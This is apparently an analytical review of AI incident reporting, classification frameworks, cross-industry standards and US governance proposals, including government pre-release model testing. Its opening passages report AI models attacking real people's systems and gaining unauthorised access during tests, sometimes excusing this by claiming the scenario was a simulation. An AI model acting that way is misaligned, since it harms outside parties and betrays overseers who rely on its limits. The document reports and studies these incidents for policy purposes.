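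The model often claimed in its reasoning that the whole scenario was a simulation, but two findings in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) weaken that excuse. When the researchers replayed the scenario, they found that the model's justifications for the belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

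A résumé screener or a gunshot detector could not have done any of this. This kind of harm requires capabilities that earlier systems lacked, so a record of past incidents gives little warning of it. The database also cannot cover models that developers have kept from the public.

In Hoffmann's defense, she was describing harm up to 2025, and she named a system's context and governance as stronger causes than its power. The July incident fits that quite well, since the model reached real people only because testers had left internet access on and the safeguards off. No one has found any lasting damage from it, while COMPAS scored more than 18,000 people in two years. Her policy advice depends only on the weaker claim that regulators who focus on powerful models alone will miss a lot of harm, and the incidents support that. The stronger claim about correlation is unproven and is not a reason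 to relax about frontier models.

The incident also doesn't fit neatly into any of the six mechanisms. "AI failure" is the closest, because nobody intended the attack. But that category was designed for systems that do their jobs badly, and this system was pursuing its task with some skill. A regulator would want to count the attack separately from a misread traffic light, because better accuracy would prevent the misreading but might make the attacking system more effective.

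### Who should report, and what

The same summer, Anthropic found more cases in its own logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Each happened during a test in which the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

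Few journalists could have discovered those incidents. A database that relies on the press depends on companies choosing to publish such incidents, which is the practical argument for requiring companies to report them.

Dixon and Frase had proposed such a duty in March 2024, as one part of a hybrid system. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate channel. Each channel covers a gap in the others. A legal duty gives consistent data but misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. Organisations tend to under-report when reporting is voluntary, especially if a report would embarrass them. Citizens catch new kinds of harm quickly but seldom know the technical cause. Frase considered citizen reporting insufficient even though she sat on the board of the organisation behind the AI Incident Database,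 which collects such reports.

The proposal draws on three US sectors. In healthcare, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the voluntary system covers only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. The evidence that reporting saves patients is weaker. After New York studied operations on the wrong patient or body part and introduced new procedures, such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with so few cases the drop could easily be due to chance.

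In transport, the road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It then ordered manufacturers to report crashes, and recorded 522 in under two years. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase. That seems right, though the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports. A rising number of AI incidents therefore doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, because a new reporting rule can also raise the count. Transport also has the National Transportation Safety Board, which uses data from flight recorders and similar devices to investigate root causes.

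Cybersecurity relied mainly on voluntary information sharing for decades before the government turned to mandates. A 2022 law directs providers of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

From these cases came four recommendations:

- set up hybrid reporting under one set of minimum federal requirements, which individual agencies can adapt
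- develop a standard classification, so that people can compare reports
- create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents
- explore automatic recording, such as a snapshot of a model's technical data at the time of an incident

The first two conflict slightly, because a standard form makes incidents easier to compare but leaves little room to record surprises. Frase and Dixon give the example of US banks, which must file a structured report on any transaction above $10,000. Criminals learned to move money without triggering one, and a later rule added reports of suspicious activity, in which banks can write pages of background in free text. These newer reports are harder to analyse but much better at revealing new crimes.

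Dixon and Frase (2025) followed up in *AI Incidents* by setting out what an incident report should contain. Its nine components are the type of event, the type of harm, its mechanism, its severity, technical information, the context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact. Developers would have to submit documentation on the model and its training data, which press reports almost never include. For types of harm, Dixon and Frase preferred the OECD's seven descriptive categories to CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm. They left a severity scale for later work.

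None of the listed fields records how many people use the system or how often. Despite its name, "exposed population size" means the number of people harmed. Regulators who adopted the whole template therefore still couldn't calculate a rate of harm. Adding a field for total use would be an easy improvement, at least for developers that run their models on their own servers and can measure use.

### The trouble with "incident"

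The 2025 template also classifies some events differently from the 2023 framework. Dixon and Frase call it a near miss when a self-driving car ignores a stop sign at a junction with no other cars, and they want the law to require reports of near misses. The 2023 framework treats a similar case, involving a red light, as only an issue, and the template leaves issues and hazards out of mandatory reporting. So whether a company must report such an event depends on which CSET paper's definitions a regulator uses. The 2025 definition seems better for learning about faults, but it could produce a very large number of reports from any company with a large fleet.

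The wider field also lacks an agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) still lists inconsistent definitions among its main points.

Wei and Heim compare reporting in nine safety-critical US industries along seven dimensions, including who reports, whether the law compels them, whether they stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. Their most useful finding for the hybrid proposal is that few reporting systems are good at both helping people learn from mistakes and holding someone responsible for them. An engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a report to the body that imposes it. Dixon and Frase want their system to serve both purposes, and Wei and Heim's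 work suggests keeping the voluntary channel well separated from enforcement. US aviation does something similar on a large scale, with the regulator running at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker.

### What the law now requires

By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates that cover general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's rules, from August 2023, make companies report illegal content and give users a way to complain, which serves censorship at least as much as safety.

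Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A broader reporting duty, for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits, was due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so this duty may not be in force yet.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can report too, so the law has two of the three channels in the hybrid proposal. Its definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the attack on the software maintainer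 would probably not qualify.

SB 53 also identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Hoffmann criticises this kind of proxy. It would exclude an error like the one in Arkansas, no matter how many people lost their care. The EU's high-risk category is based on how a system is used, so it could cover such an error.

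## Comparisons of frameworks, standards and governance proposals

A law that regulates AI systems by their use works only if the people who apply it agree on what a system does and how much harm it could cause. CSET tested that kind of agreement in 2020, before it had an Assessment team. Its researchers later compared guidance for organisations, standards from other industries and proposals for regulation, mostly by analysing documents. This method can reveal gaps and contradictions, but it can't show whether a rule protects anyone.

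### Tools for organisations

In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) compared four frameworks that CSET had developed with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. Frameworks A, B and C covered only a system's autonomy and its impact. Framework D had nine questions, including who uses the system and how it collects data. Aiken recruited 361 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They read short descriptions of AI systems and made 1,831 classifications.

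Framework C did best of the three short frameworks. Under this framework, a system has "perception" autonomy if it flags information for a person to assess, "decision" autonomy if it makes a recommendation that a person then acts on, and "action" autonomy if it acts by itself. For example, a program that recommends approving a loan has decision autonomy, and a missile-defence system that fires interceptors has action autonomy.

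Even with Framework C, users agreed on the expert answer for only 7 of 16 ratings (44%). Aiken counted users as agreeing when at least 65% of them chose the same level. The seven were the impact ratings for five of the eight systems and the autonomy ratings for only two.

Aiken concludes that descriptive labels for autonomy work better than "high", "medium" and "low", but the evidence is weak. Framework C's lead came mainly from the impact ratings, which used "high", "medium" and "low" in all three frameworks. With 16 ratings, one more success raises the score by six percentage points. The benefit of a summary table of the levels is clearer, because consistency and accuracy fell significantly when users had to work without one.

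One system scores the quality of face photographs so that developers can judge how reliable the images are for facial recognition. Surprisingly, 64% of users said it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suspects that they were reacting to public debate about facial recognition, but their answer is defensible because the scores help people build that technology. The experts also disagreed on some systems, so Aiken treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency.

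Knowing about AI didn't seem to help much. Users who said they were familiar with it did no better than the rest, and 11 government employees got 58% of their ratings right, against 52% for the online workers. Ratings were wrong partly because companies seldom publish the technical details needed for classification.

Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023), in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, sorted 45 free "process frameworks", documents that set out steps for building or using AI responsibly, by user and by focus. The users are the team that builds and runs a system or the managers who oversee it. A framework may focus on a system's components, such as its data; on the stages of its lifecycle; or on desirable characteristics, such as privacy.

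| User | Components only | Lifecycle only | Characteristics only | More than one focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and production team | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Governance team | 0 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Suppose a data scientist has to document the datasets behind a model. Because she works on development, 14 frameworks are relevant to her. She searches these by component and lifecycle stage for one that covers both data and design, and finds three. One is about testing groups of autonomous agents. The other two are about datasets, and Narayanan and Schoeberl suggest that she might pick *Datasheets for Datasets*.

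This saves her time, but the matrix doesn't help her choose between the last two, because it sorts frameworks by reader and subject and doesn't rate how well they work. An executive who wants ethical practices across a whole company has a harder choice, with nine frameworks in one cell. The matrix also leaves out laws and the formal standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, many of them behind a paywall.

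The problem has persisted since the matrix was published. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) write in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that organisations still struggle to integrate AI, and that useful techniques are easily lost among the many efforts.

CSET's Assessment team gave more detailed help with one of the 45, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Its four functions are Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (establish the context), Measure (analyse and monitor risks) and Manage (prioritise and treat them), each with categories and subcategories. Organisations can adapt the framework to their own setting by writing a "profile", and NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples.

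CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* is an outline for writing a profile based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The writer has to state who can sign off each task, who can accept a risk, and what conditions a system must meet to enter and leave each stage. The writer can also rank NIST's subcategories for each role. In CSET's example for a system operator, monitoring the live system is a high priority, measuring its performance under realistic conditions is a medium priority, and checking the rules for research on human subjects is a low priority.

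The template's layout borrows from the Pentagon's guide to writing test plans, which came from the office that Frase's teams had supported. Naming the person who may accept a risk is probably the template's most useful feature, because it becomes harder to launch a faulty system without anyone deciding to. But the organisation ranks the checks itself, so it can give an inconvenient one a low priority.

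### Standards from other industries

Voluntary guidance often comes before formal standards, which other industries have used for decades. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which Frase co-wrote with three others, drew on five workshop sessions that CSET held with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, between July and October 2022. The sessions covered banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, sustainable building and medical devices, and led to six lessons and 11 recommendations.

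The most direct warning comes from medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration can approve faster if they are substantially equivalent to earlier ones. This allows what regulators call "predicate creep", in which manufacturers make a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, until a device is quite different from the one tested.

Small changes can add up without triggering a new test, and AI systems are especially exposed to this problem because developers update them so often. If each update raised a system's error rate by 5% of its current level, the rate after 20 updates would be more than two and a half times what it was. A system can also get worse without an update if the conditions around it change. Narayanan and colleagues want agencies to decide which changes require a new test, and to review systems that affect safety or rights at least once a year.

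The report draws two lessons from banking. International regulators judge how dangerous a bank's failure would be by the bank's size, its connections and how easily others could replace it. The report proposes similar indicators for AI in critical infrastructure, since a flaw in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. The second lesson is that when regulators let large banks choose what size of financial buffer to hold within a permitted range, the banks typically chose the riskiest and most profitable end. Regulators should expect similar choices if an AI standard permits a range of error rates.

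The report also criticises how the Pentagon decides how much testing a system needs. Programmes that cost at least $3.065 billion to procure (in 2020 dollars) get more thorough testing and more oversight. Price is a poor guide for AI, because a cheap AI system that gives bad advice in combat can do great damage.

Speed is a problem for all of these ideas. Between 1981 and 2010, the US workplace safety regulator took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard. At that pace, a standard begun during the workshops would be issued in 2029.

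To apply pressure more quickly, the authors suggest an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of 98 countries it had listed, 72 reformed and came off, though those figures don't show how many would have reformed anyway. The task force also asks its members to scrutinise transactions with the worst offenders more closely, and sometimes to take countermeasures, so those countries face practical consequences as well as shame. A list of careless AI companies would need similar consequences.

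The LEED environmental standard for buildings shows how hard it is to tell whether a standard works. Researchers found that buildings meeting the standard produced 50% less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional ones, 48% less from solid waste and 5% less from transport. Other researchers found a weaker link between LEED and environmental outcomes than people had assumed. Developers who adopt LEED may have wanted to save energy and water anyway, so some of the difference could have appeared without the standard.

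Narayanan and colleagues suggest starting with simple measures, such as comparing how often organisations have security incidents. For AI, that comparison would also require usage figures, which incident reports lack. Until someone collects them, it will be hard to tell whether a popular AI standard has any effect. It might have none because it is too lenient or because only careful companies adopt it.

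After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, NIST asked for comments on the tasks the order had given it. CSET's Assessment and CyberAI teams replied in February 2024, with Narayanan as the contact. Their *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* covers six topics, including red-teaming and the criteria for calling something an error, an incident or a negative impact. The Trump administration rescinded the order a year later. The R Street Institute (2025), which promotes free markets, praised that decision and called the order's rules heavy-handed.

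### What governance proposals take for granted

If policy can change that quickly, it makes sense to invest in things that many different policies would need. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, looked for them in five US proposals, without judging which proposal was best. They defined an assumption as a condition that must be true for a proposal to work, and they used three questions to find them:

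- Which risks are important, and who should have primary oversight of frontier AI?
- Who gets which tasks, and can they carry them out?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

| Proposal | Main overseer | Some of its tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to frontier risk (2023) | The company | Internal risk framework, red-teaming, filtering of training data |
| Zero Trust AI Governance, from three civil society groups (2023) | Federal government | Enforcement of existing laws, bans on some uses, independent audits |
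| Frontier AI Regulation, from 24 scholars (2023) | Government | Safety standards, disclosure to regulators, licences |
| SB-1047, a California bill (2024) | State government | Civil liability, audits, the ability to shut models down |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks, from four US senators (2024) | Federal government | Licences, reports on large purchases of computing power |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB-1047 in September 2024. The bill was broader than SB 53, which the state later passed.

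On the first question, the bill was based on the assumption that frontier AI could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from biological weapons or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have faced civil liability, but Narayanan and colleagues identify the state as the main overseer, which would have issued guidance and enforced the law.

The second question is about the people SB-1047 needed. Outside auditors needed enough skill and access to check a frontier lab. A state agency had to be able to revise the technical definition of a covered model from 2027, and developers had to be able to turn a phrase like "unreasonable risk" into engineering decisions. Operators of computing clusters had to work out which customers were training large models.

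On the third, the bill used computing power as a proxy for danger, which Hoffmann criticises. It was also the only one of the five to assume that developers could shut a model down completely. A developer can switch off the copies on its own servers but not a stolen copy, so the shutdown plan would have worked only if security measures had prevented theft. This replaces the dispute over whether the bill was too strict with questions that someone could investigate, such as how many auditors are capable of the work.

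That question matters beyond California because four of the five proposals assume that outside auditors exist and can examine frontier systems. Yet the report cites research showing that auditors may lack independence and that audit standards are often badly scoped. Four proposals also assume that government has enough technical talent. All five depend on risk-management standards, company disclosures, and information sharing among developers, users and government. Assumptions about staff can fail, as OpenAI's did when it disbanded a team that had an important role in its plan.

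The proposals share fewer assumptions about techniques. Only two or three rely on watermarking, and the same is true of preventing model theft, tracing harm to its source and monitoring the use of computing power. The report treats this as a lack of consensus, which goes a bit too far because, as its authors acknowledge, a blank in their tables may only mean that a proposal doesn't mention the topic. The agreement among the proposals is also partly a result of how they were selected. Four of the five were chosen because they deal with frontier AI, so it's no surprise that most of them take catastrophic risk seriously.

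The 24 scholars and the drafters of SB-1047 all worried about catastrophe, but only the scholars wanted licences, and only the bill required reports from companies that sell computing power. A politician who assumes the two groups want the same rules would misjudge what each would accept.

In 2025, CSET also published a two-part analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, covering their origins, the fields they apply to, and the risks, harms and strategies they address. MIT's AI Risk Initiative has worked with CSET to map which risks and remedies appear in governance documents. Such maps can reveal risks that lawmakers have ignored, but they don't show whether a law that mentions bias reduces it. To find out, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people with and without the law.

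### The dispute over government testing

Narayanan has taken clearer positions in the press than in her reports. With Ji and Vikram Venkatram, she cautioned in *The Hill* against a Senate proposal to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. In a later *Newsweek* article, she and Matthias Oschinski challenged the common framing of AI policy as a choice between innovation and regulation. In March 2026 she, Ji and Venkatram published an early analysis of the White House's national AI policy framework and the prospects for legislation.

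By summer the debate had moved from Congress to the review of individual models. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate unreleased models for cybersecurity and national security risks, according to CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using it, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

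Narayanan contributed to a TechCrunch article that July on the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves such models, according to CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026). *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported unease among technology firms and policy groups, and an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

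The White House then wrote a framework for these reviews, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that there were no plans to publish it. Developers can reportedly hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework is said to cover closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that neither term was clearly defined (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

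Narayanan's three questions are hard to apply to a framework like that. An outsider can guess at the risks it addresses, but can't check whether the reviewers have the skills they need or whether 30 days is enough for tests that would reveal a dangerous ability. When a model is approved, the public learns that it passed the review but not what the review required.

Critics of regulation object to the secrecy too. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government's approach could become as prescriptive as licensing and fails to build trust, which is the main reason to have evaluations. This objection is compatible with the more common one that mandatory testing slows innovation by adding cost and delay.

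Some evidence supports the worry about cost. Narayanan and colleagues cite an EU study that put compliance for one high-risk AI product at a couple of hundred thousand euros for a company without an existing quality management system. A frontier lab could easily afford that, but a start-up might drop the product. In the American case, smaller labs told Fortune they feared that review would favour government-approved closed models.

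To address the cost problem, *Repurposing the Wheel* proposes matching the amount of testing to the risk and helping small firms comply. The US workplace safety regulator keeps its advisers separate from its inspectors. A small business can ask for a free visit from the advisers, who don't report violations to the inspectors, and inspections are suspended until the case closes. The paper recommends that Congress try a similar office for AI in the Commerce Department.

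Such an office would make rules easier to understand and follow, but it couldn't shorten the tests. The report counts more than 6,200 outreach activities in a year under its workplace model, but it doesn't measure whether the model saved firms money or prevented injuries. Advisers would also need rules they could explain. The government could publish its definitions and criteria but keep the test questions secret, so that a small lab would know whether the review applied to it and developers still couldn't train their models to pass.
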